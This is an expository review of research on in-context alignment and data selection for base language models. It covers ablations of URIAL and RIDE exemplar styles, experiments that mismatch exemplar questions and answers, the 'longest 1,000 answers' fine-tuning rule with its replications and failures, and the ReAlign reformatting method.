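The full URIAL prompt raised Llama-2-7B's average on just-eval-instruct by 1.15 points over a prompt with plain exemplars. Because it added the greeting, numbered list, extra explanation and closing summary together, a prompt writer can't tell from that figure which parts to copy. To separate their effects, researchers run an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time and measures the effect.

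### What a clean ablation needs

URIAL differs from plain exemplars in its preamble and in the content and length of its answers, as well as their style, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of style. The preamble probably matters least, because in tests by Huang and colleagues it did little for ordinary quality when used with restyled exemplars, though it might do more with plain ones.

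A clean test of one feature, such as the numbered list, has five requirements:

1. Every version of the prompt has the same questions in the same order, and the answers contain the same facts.
2. Only the one feature changes.
3. The preamble, the headings and the decoding settings stay fixed, since a repetition penalty alone can do much of the exemplars' work.
4. The researcher records the length of the exemplars and of the model's answers.
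5. The researcher repeats the test with other questions in the exemplars and with other base models, because a feature may help only some of them.

If a language model does the rewriting, the test also needs a neutral rewrite, where the model rewrites each answer without any instruction about style. Otherwise any improvement from corrected grammar or added facts will look like an effect of the style. A similar control would help for URIAL's renewable-energy answer: a single plain paragraph of about 250 words with the same explanations. Comparing this paragraph with the nine-word answer would measure the effect of the added content, and comparing it with URIAL's version would measure the effect of the formatting and tone.

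Features can also depend on one another. Let S(a, b) be the average score of a prompt, where a and b are 1 if the prompt has each of two features and 0 if it doesn't. The interaction between the features is

[S(1, 1) − S(0, 1)] − [S(1, 0) − S(0, 0)],

which is the effect of the first feature when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. The Llama-2-7B results of Huang and colleagues give a clear example. Without format marks, the preamble raised the score from 1.91 to 3.10 when there were no exemplars, but only from 4.28 to 4.34 when there were. The interaction is 0.06 − 1.19 = −1.13, so an average effect of the preamble would describe neither case.

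To measure how features interact, a researcher has to test every combination. Testing three features, such as an opener, a list and a closing summary, takes eight versions of the prompt.

### Value impact

Of the studies of restyling discussed so far, RIDE comes closest to a test of separate styles. Hua and colleagues had a base model answer each validation question q twice, once without an exemplar, giving the answer o, and once with the exemplar c in the prompt, giving o_c. A judge scored both answers on the six aspects of just-eval-instruct. For an aspect v, such as clarity, the effect on one question is

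δ(q) = v(o_c) − v(o),

and the value impact is the average of these effects over the set of questions Q:

value impact = (1/|Q|) × Σ δ(q).

A value impact of 0.5 on clarity means adding the exemplar made the answers half a point clearer on average. A negative value means the model did better with no exemplar.

They first used this measure to find styles worth testing. For each aspect, they took the candidate exemplar with the highest value impact and looked for a feature that might explain it. Instructions for a French press scored highest on helpfulness and clarity, which suggested numbered steps. A formal letter to a landlord scored highest on depth, which suggested length, and a friendly list of bands scored highest on engagement, which suggested a human tone.

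One exemplar per aspect is weak evidence. The letter beat the coffee instructions on depth by only 0.60 to 0.59, and it lowered clarity by 0.67. So the next step was more important. GPT-4o rewrote the 20 best factual exemplars in each style, and the researchers measured value impact again.

They also described this step in the terms of causal inference. An exemplar's content affects its style, since a recipe usually comes as a list, and it also affects the score. Comparing existing lists with existing paragraphs would therefore mix the effect of the list with the effect of the subject. Setting the style deliberately, for the same content, breaks the link. They write the effect of style s compared with style s′ on alignment, A, as

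ATE(s, s′) = E[A | do(S = s)] − E[A | do(S = s′)],

where ATE stands for average treatment effect and do(S = s) means that the researcher imposes the style. This works only if the rewriting leaves the content alone, and GPT-4o added facts to some of the exemplars.

### What each style gained and lost

These are the average value impacts of the 20 factual exemplars:

| Aspect | Unchanged | Three-part | Lengthy | Human tone | All three combined |
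|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.69 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Depth | 0.19 | −0.42 | 0.42 | −0.57 | 0.74 |
| Engagement | −0.56 | −1.63 | −1.47 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| Clarity | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Safety | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

The three-part structure has the same average score as the unchanged answers because large gains and losses cancel out. Helpfulness rose by 0.93 points and clarity by 0.40, while engagement fell by 1.07 and depth by 0.61. With structured exemplars, the base model's answers were much less engaging than with no exemplar. A plausible reason is that the model copied a layout of labels and short items, which is easy to follow but impersonal and lacks depth.

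Human tone raised engagement, whereas structure and length each lowered it when used alone. Combining all three styles worked better than any one of them, and the gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains. Compared with the unchanged exemplars, structure added nothing to the average, length added 0.19 and tone added 0.36, a total of 0.55, but the combination added 0.84. Most of the extra gain was in engagement, where the combined style scored higher than human tone alone. Longer and more organised answers may be more engaging once they sound friendly.

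The experiment covers five of the eight possible combinations, leaving out the three that pair two styles. It therefore can't show whether a friendly, detailed paragraph would do as well as a friendly, detailed list. This matters to prompt writers because lists are the feature most likely to suit some questions badly.

The ranking also depends heavily on engagement, whose values vary much more widely than those of the other aspects. Averaging only the other five aspects gives 0.96 for the combination, 0.74 for length, 0.54 for three-part structure, 0.50 for human tone and 0.33 for the unchanged exemplars. The combination still comes first, but human tone drops from second to fourth. Someone building an assistant for technical manuals, where charm matters little, should put detail and structure ahead of warmth.

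All four rewritten versions raised helpfulness by about a point or more over the originals, even though GPT-4o had very different instructions for each. This suggests part of the gain came from GPT-4o rewriting the answer at all. For example, the original durian answer begins several sentences with a lower-case letter, which the rewrite corrects. Hua and colleagues did not include a neutral rewrite to measure that part of the gain.

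Two of the three printed originals that became RIDE's factual set were already numbered lists with labelled items, so the three-part style could add only an introduction and a summary to them. The figures may therefore understate the effect of turning a paragraph into a list.

### How much weight the figures can bear

The 50 validation questions came from just-eval-instruct, and Hua and colleagues kept them separate from the questions in their final tests. Fifty is a small number for scores of this kind. Suppose the difference between two prompts' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of one point. A test with 80% power can then detect an average difference of about

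2.8 × 1 / √50 ≈ 0.4.

The combined style's lead of 0.84 over the unchanged answers is well above this, while the gap of 0.17 between human tone and length is well below it. Averaging over 20 exemplars removes some noise, but all 20 were tested on the same 50 questions, so if those questions happened to suit one style, they would favour it every time. If the sample had the same mix as the full benchmark, only about ten questions tested safety.

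One bias probably worked against restyling. The 20 exemplars were those whose unchanged versions had scored best on the same questions, and some of that success was luck that rewritten versions wouldn't share.

The judge is a greater concern because GPT-4o had also rewritten the exemplars, so it may have preferred answers that resembled its own writing. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM judge may reward some styles more than people would, and recommend adding human evaluation. GPT-4o had the weakest preference for markdown of the judges in Soumik's tests, which is mildly reassuring, but that result doesn't show whether it prefers its own phrasing.

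Their comparison with URIAL is also weaker evidence about style than it seems, because RIDE and URIAL answers are written in nearly the same manner. The combined-style instructions include a worked example, an answer about deep-frying a turkey, that matches almost word for word an exemplar in another version of the URIAL prompt, which Zhao and colleagues print in full. So GPT-4o learned the "combined" style from URIAL. When RIDE beats URIAL, the likelier causes are its choice of questions and its longer, more detailed answers.

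### Whether RIDE's gains come from length

Hua and colleagues argue that RIDE improves the content of answers without making them longer. They tested three RIDE sets against URIAL on the AlpacaEval questions, and GPT-4o scored each answer separately. Each cell gives the average score on the five ordinary aspects, then the average length in words.

| Prompt | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
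| URIAL | 3.99 (239) | 4.34 (197) | 3.56 (203) |
| RIDE, three factual exemplars | 4.08 (264) | 4.56 (277) | 3.62 (209) |
| RIDE, two factual and one safety exemplar, combined style | 4.00 (265) | 4.52 (277) | 3.61 (199) |
| RIDE, two factual and one safety exemplar, refusal style | 3.98 (243) | 4.47 (251) | 3.60 (192) |

The paper's main evidence is that the factual set beat the combined-style safety set on Llama and Mistral with shorter answers. But those answers were only about one and a half words shorter on Llama and half a word shorter on Mistral. The relevant comparison is with URIAL, where the largest gain, from 4.34 to 4.56 on Mistral, came with answers 41% longer.

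Across the table's nine comparisons between a RIDE set and URIAL, the sets that lengthened answers most also tended to gain most, with a correlation of about 0.9. A straight line fitted to the nine points gives a gain of about 0.03 points when answers are equally long. This is a rough estimate from only three models, and it doesn't show that length caused the gains, because detailed exemplars may make answers both longer and better.

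The OLMo results best support the claim about length. There, two RIDE sets scored 0.04 and 0.05 points higher than URIAL with answers 6% and 2% shorter. These differences are tiny, and the OLMo tests used only RIDE prompts shortened to fit its context window. On Llama, one RIDE set made answers 11% longer but gained only 0.01 points, so extra length did not guarantee a much higher score.

With the three factual exemplars, Mistral's scores rose most for depth, by 0.48 points, followed by helpfulness (0.25), engagement (0.22), clarity (0.11) and factual accuracy (0.07). Factual accuracy fell by 0.04 on Llama and 0.02 on OLMo. Hua and colleagues report that RIDE beats URIAL in "factuality" on every model, but they use that word for the average of all five aspects, so the result doesn't mean that RIDE's answers contained fewer errors.

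They ran a test that a preference for long answers should affect much less. They selected MT-Bench questions with one verifiable answer and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark each response as right, wrong or uncertain. The percentages imply 20 questions with two turns each, or 40 responses per model. Llama got 11 right with the three factual exemplars, up from 8 with URIAL. Mistral got 17, up from 13, and OLMo got 14, up from 12. These gains of two to four responses are encouraging but could easily be chance, especially since the models answered the same questions.

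Mistral's overall gain on MT-Bench came from four subjects. With the same exemplars, it improved by 1.05 points out of 10 on humanities, 0.68 on role-play, 0.60 on science and 0.55 on writing. Its scores for mathematics and reasoning didn't change, and those for coding and extracting information fell. This fits the token-shift and last-layer studies, in which style accounted for much more of an answer's manner than of its calculations.

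### Swapping the answers between questions

Earlier research on classification had found that exemplars with random labels work almost as well as those with correct labels, which suggested that exemplars mainly teach format. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this holds for open-ended answers by mismatching the exemplars' questions and answers.

They used a version of URIAL whose exemplars are the renewable-energy question, a sum about selling clips and the turkey question. They scored first-turn answers on MT-Bench under seven conditions, then repeated the test with three more exemplars, which they had found by searching for ones that gave high MT-Bench scores.

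| Exemplars in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 7.43 | 6.95 | 7.81 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 7.02 | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| None | 6.52 | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Answers from the same category | 6.24 | 4.63 | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 5.53 | 4.48 | 5.10 |
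| Answers shifted by one question | 5.04 | 5.59 | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Answers from another category | 4.13 | 1.50 | 3.73 | 4.36 |

The answers without their questions kept about nine-tenths of the three-exemplar gain on Mistral and about four-fifths on Llama. A few sample answers were enough to establish how the assistant writes. However, the gain is only about half a point, because the decoding settings had already made the base model fairly capable.

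Shifting the answers by one place, so that each followed the wrong question, lowered Mistral's score by almost two points, to well below its score with no exemplars. The answers still had the same greetings, lists and summaries, so good style isn't enough by itself. The model also picks up the relation between question and answer, and apparently learns from mismatched pairs that a reply needn't address its question. Leaving the questions out avoids this problem, which would explain why answers without questions do so well.

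Example questions without answers also hurt performance, probably because the model continues a list of questions with another question. The tuned Mistral model instead sometimes tried to answer every question in the prompt, and its first-answer score fell from 7.92 to 4.29.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that correct content and, especially, correct style are crucial. Their evidence on style is that substituting an answer from the same category, such as the answer to a different coding question, did little damage with three exemplars, while substituting one from another category did a great deal. But a coding answer is also closer in subject to a coding question, so relevance as well as style may explain the difference.

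The order of the bad conditions also varies. With six exemplars, shifted answers were the worst case for Llama but the least harmful mismatch for Mistral. In every column, correct pairs do best and answers without questions come second. The lead of correct pairs also grows with six exemplars, but it is exaggerated because the search chose those pairs for their MT-Bench scores.

### Exemplars that nobody restyled

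Zhao and colleagues tested whether exemplars need URIAL's particular style by keeping its preamble and replacing its exemplars with three drawn at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs that each combine two randomly chosen skills. They repeated the draw to get five sets. On MT-Bench's first questions, the random exemplars matched URIAL's on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and did better on Llama-3.1-8B. Three random exemplars from another dataset, Evol-Instruct, did worse than URIAL's, so the choice of source matters.

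The difference was larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the win rate includes a correction for length. Random SkillMix exemplars averaged 12.5% on Mistral and 11.6% on Llama, compared with 8.2% and 7.3% for URIAL's exemplars, so length alone is unlikely to explain their advantage.

Like URIAL's answers, the two printed SkillMix answers are long and organised under headings, and they end by drawing the material together. Neither greets the user or offers further help. So warmth seems unnecessary on these benchmarks, while organised detail may be necessary. This is only a suggestion, because SkillMix's questions also differ from URIAL's in difficulty and subject. Moreover, GPT-4 Turbo wrote both printed answers and is the opponent on AlpacaEval 2.0, so a judge that favours its style may also favour answers that imitate it.

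Huang and colleagues made a closer comparison by keeping URIAL's renewable-energy, torture and turkey questions and replacing the answers with GPT-4's. The table gives the scores and lengths for URIAL's answers and then GPT-4's, both with URIAL's own preamble and format.

| Llama-2 base model | Five ordinary aspects | Safety | Average of all six | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.04 / 3.90 | 4.97 / 3.50 | 4.19 / 3.84 | 212 / 406 |
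| 13B | 4.36 / 4.39 | 4.95 / 3.84 | 4.46 / 4.30 | 224 / 284 |
| 70B | 4.79 / 4.79 | 5.00 / 4.92 | 4.83 / 4.81 | 175 / 188 |

URIAL's example answers led to higher scores at 7B and 13B. At 70B, GPT-4's example answers scored higher in three of the four combinations of preamble and format, though by no more than 0.07 points, which is close to a tie on 100 ordinary and 100 malicious questions. The table shows the one combination where they did not score higher. With GPT-4's examples, the 7B model's answers were nearly twice as long but scored lower on four of the five ordinary aspects, which again suggests that the judge, GPT-4o, was not simply rewarding length.

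The near-tie on ordinary questions is less surprising given how similar the two sets of answers are. GPT-4's answer about renewable energy opens with "Certainly!", announces a list, explains six numbered sources and ends with a sentence on their benefits and challenges. It lacks only the "Hello!" and closing invitation of URIAL's answer. Lin and colleagues modelled URIAL's style on ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the comparison shows that carefully writing the answers by hand adds little to what GPT-4 does by default.

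### Adding one sentence

Most of the gap at 7B and all of it at 13B came from safety, and Huang and colleagues traced part of it to a single sentence. GPT-4's answer to the torture question discourages revenge and gives detailed advice, but it never says that it won't help, whereas URIAL's answer includes the refusal "However, I cannot assist with that request". The researchers inserted that sentence at the same point in GPT-4's answer, changed nothing else and reran the malicious questions.

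| Llama-2 base model | GPT-4's answers, safety | With the added sentence | URIAL's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.50 | 3.88 | 4.97 |
| 13B | 3.84 | 4.36 | 4.95 |
| 70B | 4.92 | 4.93 | 5.00 |

The sentence closed about a quarter of the gap at 7B and nearly half of it at 13B. At 70B there was almost no gap to close. The number of answers with the lowest safety score fell from 32 to 23 at 7B and from 21 to 11 at 13B. The drop of nine answers out of 100 at 7B could be chance, but the change at 13B is in the same direction. The models' replies to malicious questions also became shorter, by about a fifth at 7B and a quarter at 13B, perhaps because refusals contain less advice.

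The seven-word change is small and well defined, so this experiment comes closest of these to a clean ablation. It still leaves more than half of the gap unexplained at both smaller sizes. It also measures only the benefit of a stock refusal, which Kim and Kim found to have considerable drawbacks on harmless requests.

A prompt writer could apply the same method to the ordinary exemplars by deleting only the greetings, only the closing invitations or only the list numbers, and testing each version on the same questions. The explanations would not change, so the exemplars would keep their facts and most of their length.

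## Choosing the longest answers as fine-tuning data

A prompt has room for only a few restyled examples, but a fine-tuning dataset may hold 50,000 answers, too many to rewrite by hand. Researchers therefore look for simple rules for selecting the best examples. One of the simplest is to fine-tune the base model on only the 1,000 longest answers. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao et al., 2024) proposed this as a baseline and found that it often beat selection methods that take much more labor or computation.

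### The test against LIMA and AlpaGasus

Zhao and colleagues applied the rule to two synthetic datasets. Alpaca contains 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Evol-Instruct contains 70,000, which ChatGPT answered after several rounds of rewriting had made the questions harder or more varied. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the longest answers from each dataset, and Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on the longest from Alpaca. The rivals were:

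- LIMA, the 1,000 hand-curated examples of Zhou and colleagues;
- AlpaGasus, for which GPT-3.5-Turbo graded every Alpaca example from 1 to 5 (its makers kept the 9,000 that scored at least 4.5, and Zhao and colleagues used the top 1,000 to match the other sets in size);
- the full dataset.

Selecting answers by length gives very different data from selecting them by GPT-3.5-Turbo's grades. Most of the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers had a grade of 3.5, so AlpaGasus excluded them.

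GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 compared the models' answers to 1,030 new instructions, with each pair presented in both orders. With Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the longest-Alpaca model to the LIMA model in 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA model in 28.3%, and rated the rest as ties. Choosing the longest answers had a smaller lead over AlpaGasus's method on Evol-Instruct, perhaps because that dataset has better answers to begin with.

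The researchers also compared the 1,000 longest answers with 1,000 random ones and with the 1,000 shortest, and they added a third source, Open-Hermes, which has about a million examples. PaLM-2 judged the direct comparisons, and the last column gives MT-Bench scores.

| Source | Longest against random, won / lost | Longest against shortest, won / lost | MT-Bench: shortest, random, longest |
|---|---|---|---|
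| Alpaca | 72.1% / 9.9% | 97.0% / 0.4% | 1.78, 3.74, 3.96 |
| Evol-Instruct | 39.7% / 31.2% | 93.4% / 1.7% | 2.34, 4.03, 4.27 |
| Open-Hermes | 84.3% / 5.3% | 95.9% / 0.6% | 1.46, 4.06, 4.18 |

On MT-Bench, models fine-tuned on randomly chosen answers scored 1.7 to 2.6 points higher than those fine-tuned on the shortest answers. Choosing the longest answers added only 0.1 to 0.2 points over random choice. By this measure, most of the benefit comes from leaving out very short answers.

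The training settings also differed in the comparison with the full datasets. Zhao and colleagues trained on each small set for 15 passes with a window of 2,048 tokens, but on the full sets for three passes with a window of 512. The comparisons with LIMA and the 1,000 AlpaGasus examples don't have this problem.

### Whether the judges simply liked length

One objection is that a model trained on long answers writes long answers, which LLM judges tend to favour. Zhao and colleagues respond mainly with a comparison to LIMA, whose training answers are more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca answers. The two Llama-2-7B models wrote answers of similar length on the 1,030 test instructions, yet the judges preferred the model trained on Alpaca answers.

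Their win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 show a less clear pattern. Each cell gives the win rate, then the average answer length as a percentage of the LIMA model's.

| Training set | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.74% (43%) | 3.90% (51%) | 3.42% (38%) |
| AlpaGasus, top 1,000 | 2.69% (55%) | 4.87% (49%) | 4.91% (42%) |
| LIMA | 2.74% (100%) | 5.64% (100%) | 6.76% (100%) |
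| Longest 1,000 from Alpaca | 3.16% (133%) | 4.80% (101%) | 7.13% (78%) |
| The same 1,000, rewritten | 6.00% (127%) | 8.44% (150%) | 11.74% (98%) |

With Llama-2-7B, the model fine-tuned on the longest Alpaca answers led the LIMA model by 0.42 points, or three or four of the 805 instructions, and its answers were a third longer. With Llama-2-13B, the answer lengths were equal and the LIMA model did better, both on these instructions and in direct comparisons. Mistral provides the best evidence for choosing the longest answers, since the model fine-tuned on them beat the LIMA model with answers about a fifth shorter. Even with Mistral, the LIMA model did better on MT-Bench, scoring 6.18 against 5.80.

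The researchers also tested the effect of length by changing it directly. They blocked the token that ends an answer until the models trained on all of Alpaca and on AlpaGasus had written 150 tokens, which made their answers about as long as the longest-Alpaca model's. The judges still preferred the longest-Alpaca model. This is a weak test, because a model that can't stop when it has finished will usually pad. A fairer test used prompts to get answers of similar length from the Mistral models, for example 197 tokens from the full-Alpaca model and 184 from the longest-Alpaca one, and the judges' preference held.

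They also doubled the limit on answer length for their best Llama-2-7B model. Its answers grew by 38% on average, but its win rate fell slightly, from 7.88% to 7.83%. Only answers that had already hit the limit could grow, and many of those were probably repetitive. The result therefore shows that judges don't reward text that runs on, but not how they treat longer answers that add useful content.

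The human evaluation is the most persuasive evidence against judge bias. People who were told to ignore length compared answers to 100 instructions, and in 71.0% of 425 judgments they preferred the model trained on the longest Alpaca answers to the one trained on all of Alpaca. But the full-Alpaca model was a weak baseline, and the study did not include a human comparison with LIMA or AlpaGasus.

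Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the same rule independently in the same month and checked GPT-4's verdicts by hand. The check covered 50 comparisons that the longest-Alpaca model had won against the full-Alpaca model. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well, but GPT-4 had chosen the more detailed one, and the human reader agreed that the detail made it more helpful. GPT-4 had picked a worse answer for its detail in only four cases. When Shen told GPT-4 not to let length influence it, 94% of its verdicts stayed the same. This may mean the verdicts never depended on length, or the instruction had little effect.

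### Having a model criticise and rewrite the answers

The last row of the AlpacaEval table comes from a second step. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo each selected question and answer and asked it why the answer was not good in terms of helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, detail and structure. They then asked it to write a better answer with the same content, perhaps by adjusting the detail or adding bullet points.

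Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers nearly doubled Llama-2-7B's win rate, although the model's answers became slightly shorter. Its new win rate of 6.00% also exceeded the 4.96% of Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had tuned on 27,000 examples and three million preference pairs. Averaged over the three base models, GPT-4 preferred the rewritten version in 59.9% of direct comparisons with LIMA and preferred LIMA in 20.2%. Rewriting produced a larger gain than selecting by length, so manner and structure seem to matter more than length, at least when GPT-4 is the judge. GPT-4 may also favor the format that another OpenAI model produces.

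Rewriting the longest answers from Evol-Instruct helped less, raising the win rate from 4.09% to 5.12%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo handled texts of thousands of tokens poorly.

They also tested the Llama-2-7B models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, leaving out a fifth, HellaSwag, because some of its questions also appear in LIMA's training data. The base model averaged 53.1%, the longest-Alpaca and AlpaGasus models about 54%, LIMA 55.9% and the rewritten version 56.4%. Choosing answers by length alone therefore didn't lower the average, but the hand-curated LIMA set raised it more.

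The fine-tuned model probably learned to answer more carefully and gained almost no facts, though the researchers suggest that fine-tuning can improve factual accuracy. About four-fifths of the rewritten version's gain over the base model came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions. Its score there rose from 39.0% to 49.6%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 46.6% to 46.8%.

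### Why long answers might make good training data

Zhao and colleagues suppose that long answers contain more to learn and are harder to memorise, whereas Shen starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis and treats length as a rough sign of the detailed, considerate manner people like.

Some evidence supports the idea that length is a proxy for detail. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into many separate features, to count how many features each Alpaca text activated. The count had a correlation of 0.92 with length. But any longer text has more chances to activate a new feature, so padding could raise the count too.

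Long answers may also make good training data because they are harder to learn. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's errors fell more slowly during training on the longest answers than on random or short ones, and took this as a sign that the longest answers taught more. But muddled answers would also be hard to learn, so this evidence isn't conclusive. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from training data for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Selecting questions by the length of a language model's response, or by a model's rating of their difficulty, worked better than the filters developers typically use on pretraining text. The response length helped to choose the questions, and a separate teacher model wrote the training answers.

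The gain from rewriting favours Shen's account, because rewriting changed the style of the answers but had little effect on the length of the model's output. Shen also found that about 70% of the instructions with the longest Alpaca answers use one of four verbs: "write", "generate", "create" or "compose". Choosing answers by length therefore changes the mix of tasks as well as the style, and some of its success may come from test questions that ask for similar writing.

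Finally, 1,000 long answers contain more training text than 1,000 random ones. *OnceSelect* (2026) uses a length rule as a baseline to check whether a selection method gains only by picking examples with more tokens, and *DeGMatch* (2026) still uses the rule as a baseline for reasoning data. A better control would be a random set matched in length to the selected one. *MADS* (2026) did this for question length, and the matched random set gained 2.28% on average, against 5.10% for the set its own method selected. Matching answer length in the same way would help separate the explanations above.

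### Replications and failures

Shen's results mostly agree with those of Zhao and colleagues. Shen scores a model by its share of wins minus its share of losses, plus 1, so scores run from 0 to 2 and a tie is 1. The model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers scored 1.45 against one fine-tuned on the full dataset and 1.46 against one fine-tuned on a random 1,000. On Dolly, 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees, the scores were 1.14 and 1.28. Models fine-tuned on the shortest answers scored between 0.15 and 0.21 against those fine-tuned on the full datasets.

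The two studies' results differ on Evol-Instruct, which Shen calls WizardLM. Zhao and colleagues found that training on the 1,000 longest answers worked better than training on the full dataset. Shen found that it worked worse, and that it took 4,200 answers to do better than the full dataset. Training settings may explain this, because Shen used the same settings for every set, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained for five times as many passes on the small sets as on the full datasets.

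In a broader test, however, choosing the longest answers did not consistently beat random selection. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) fine-tuned Llama-7B in more than 60 configurations, combining selection methods with four source datasets and several set sizes. They scored AlpacaEval answers with the length-controlled win rate, which the original papers on these methods had not reported. Only DEITA, which combines quality scores with a check for similar examples, consistently beat random selection.

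The ranking of methods also changed with the number of examples and the benchmark. One method was the best on Dolly with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. At larger sizes, methods with higher win rates tended to do worse on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found similar instability in selecting data for a particular task, with trends that held for one pool of candidates disappearing for another.

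Selection may still have some value. In most of Diddee and Ippolito's tests, random sets drawn only from data that every method had rejected did worse than the other sets. A length-controlled score may also remove some of the real benefit of detailed answers. But this evidence doesn't justify assuming that choosing the longest answers will beat a random sample on a new dataset. The rule does cost almost nothing to apply, whereas one rival method cost $111 to run on Alpaca, when fine-tuning on the whole dataset cost about $16.

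Later selection methods suggest that moderately long answers can be enough. *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively* (2024) beat the length rule on Alpaca with shorter answers, and about half of the combined data appeared in both selections. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), the selected answers averaged 193 tokens, compared with 282 and 317 for two competing methods, so the paper argues that its gains don't come from longer data.

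### Results on current models

The rule failed badly in a recent large-scale test. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, fine-tuned Ling-mini-2.0, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 70,000 examples from a pool of two million. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Training set | School maths | Knowledge | Code | Reasoning | Average |
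|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 90.75 | 78.50 | 84.07 | 79.68 | 83.25 |
| Random 70,000 | 91.28 | 77.28 | 83.37 | 78.39 | 82.58 |
| Longest 70,000 | 89.02 | 75.35 | 74.85 | 57.74 | 74.24 |

A larger selection of 100,000 gave almost the same gap, 74.53 against 82.55. Shu and colleagues don't explain the drop. They measured the total length of all the answers in a conversation, so the rule would have favoured long dialogues. They also mention that fine-tuning cuts sequences at a length limit. If this removed the ends of the longest answers, the model would have trained on many unfinished ones. Their benchmarks have right answers and don't use a judge, so the drop doesn't directly contradict the gains in chat.

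Studies of reasoning models that chose examples by the length of their written-out working give mixed results. In *s1* (2025), a model fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples with the longest working scored 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, against 52.0% for a random 1,000, a difference of about 15 questions. On competition maths the two were level, at 90.4% and 90.6%, and a set chosen for variety and quality as well as length reached 93.0%. *Z1* (2025) reports an average of 50.8 for the longest examples and 48.5 for 16,000 random ones, but the model trained on the longest examples also reasoned about 30% longer before it answered.

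Long reasoning can also be a sign of a wrong answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss wrote shorter reasoning on average when they were right. For a given problem, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. This may be consistent with the *OpenThoughts* result, since a question that draws long answers is probably hard, but an unusually long answer to one question may come from a model that has made a mistake and not recovered. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) cites similar evidence that the shortest of several attempts is often more reliable than the longest, and proposes training on reasoning with the middle removed.

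### When the rule misleads

Sorting by length discards short answers that are correct and complete. A good answer to a yes-or-no question or a request for a capital city takes one line, and a training set without such answers gives the model no examples of when to stop early. In the AlpacaEval results, Llama-2-7B's answers were about three times as long after training on the longest Alpaca answers as after training on all of Alpaca. The model trained on the longest answers still summarised long documents about as well as the AlpaGasus model, but the study scored those summaries by how many words they shared with reference summaries, which is little evidence of whether the model's answers are too long on other tasks.

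More detail also leaves more room for error. Asked for a five-day Swiss itinerary, the longest-Alpaca model gave a sensible plan for each day but recommended a supposedly famous cheese that doesn't exist. The LIMA model's answer was long because it listed "City Tour" five times for a single day, and it broke off before the end.

Padding is a particular risk in data written by a language model, because a model can expand an answer without adding information. In Soumik's tests, a length rule would usually choose the expanded answers over the originals. *SEER* (2025) instead filters out the longest machine-written reasoning. It first removes invalid outputs, then drops any reasoning longer than the median length plus the median distance from that median, because the few very long examples tend to come from looping or overthinking.

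Setting a minimum length is a safer way to use answer length. *JT-DA* (2025), a paper on questions about tables, drops answers shorter than 5 tokens or 25 characters unless they come with reasoning. This removes the kind of data that did worst in Zhao and colleagues' tests without favouring the longest answers. Someone who still wants to rank by length can first remove repetitive or cut-off answers, then rank within each type of task and keep some short answers. When Zhao and colleagues chose the longest answers from Open-Hermes while preserving its mix of sources, the MT-Bench score rose from 4.18 to 4.31 with Llama-2-7B and from 6.83 to 6.97 with Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B trained on the full million examples scored 7.22.

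## Rewriting fine-tuning answers into a better format

Choosing only the longest answers leaves most of a fine-tuning dataset unused. In research on that method, the largest gain came from having a model rewrite the chosen answers. A developer can also keep every question and have a language model rewrite all the answers, which applies the idea of restyling prompt examples to training data. A prompt writer can check three rewritten answers sentence by sentence, but a developer with 50,000 needs explicit rules and automatic checks.

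### How ReAlign rewrites a dataset

ReAlign, the method in *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), gives each kind of task its own format, whereas RIDE's combined-style prompt gave every answer the same layout.

1. People write the formats. The researchers used a list of 46 tasks, such as writing an email or solving a maths puzzle. They studied where GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard formatted answers badly and what users preferred, then described a good layout for each task. The email format covers the subject line, greeting, body, closing and signature. The one for maths puzzles asks for a short analysis, a list of steps, an explanation and the result.
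2. A fine-tuned Llama-2-13B model assigns each question to a task. It classified 78% of 143 test questions correctly, so roughly one question in five may get the wrong format.
3. For five tasks that depend on facts, such as open questions and fact-checking, a program searches Google and keeps the top five results as evidence.
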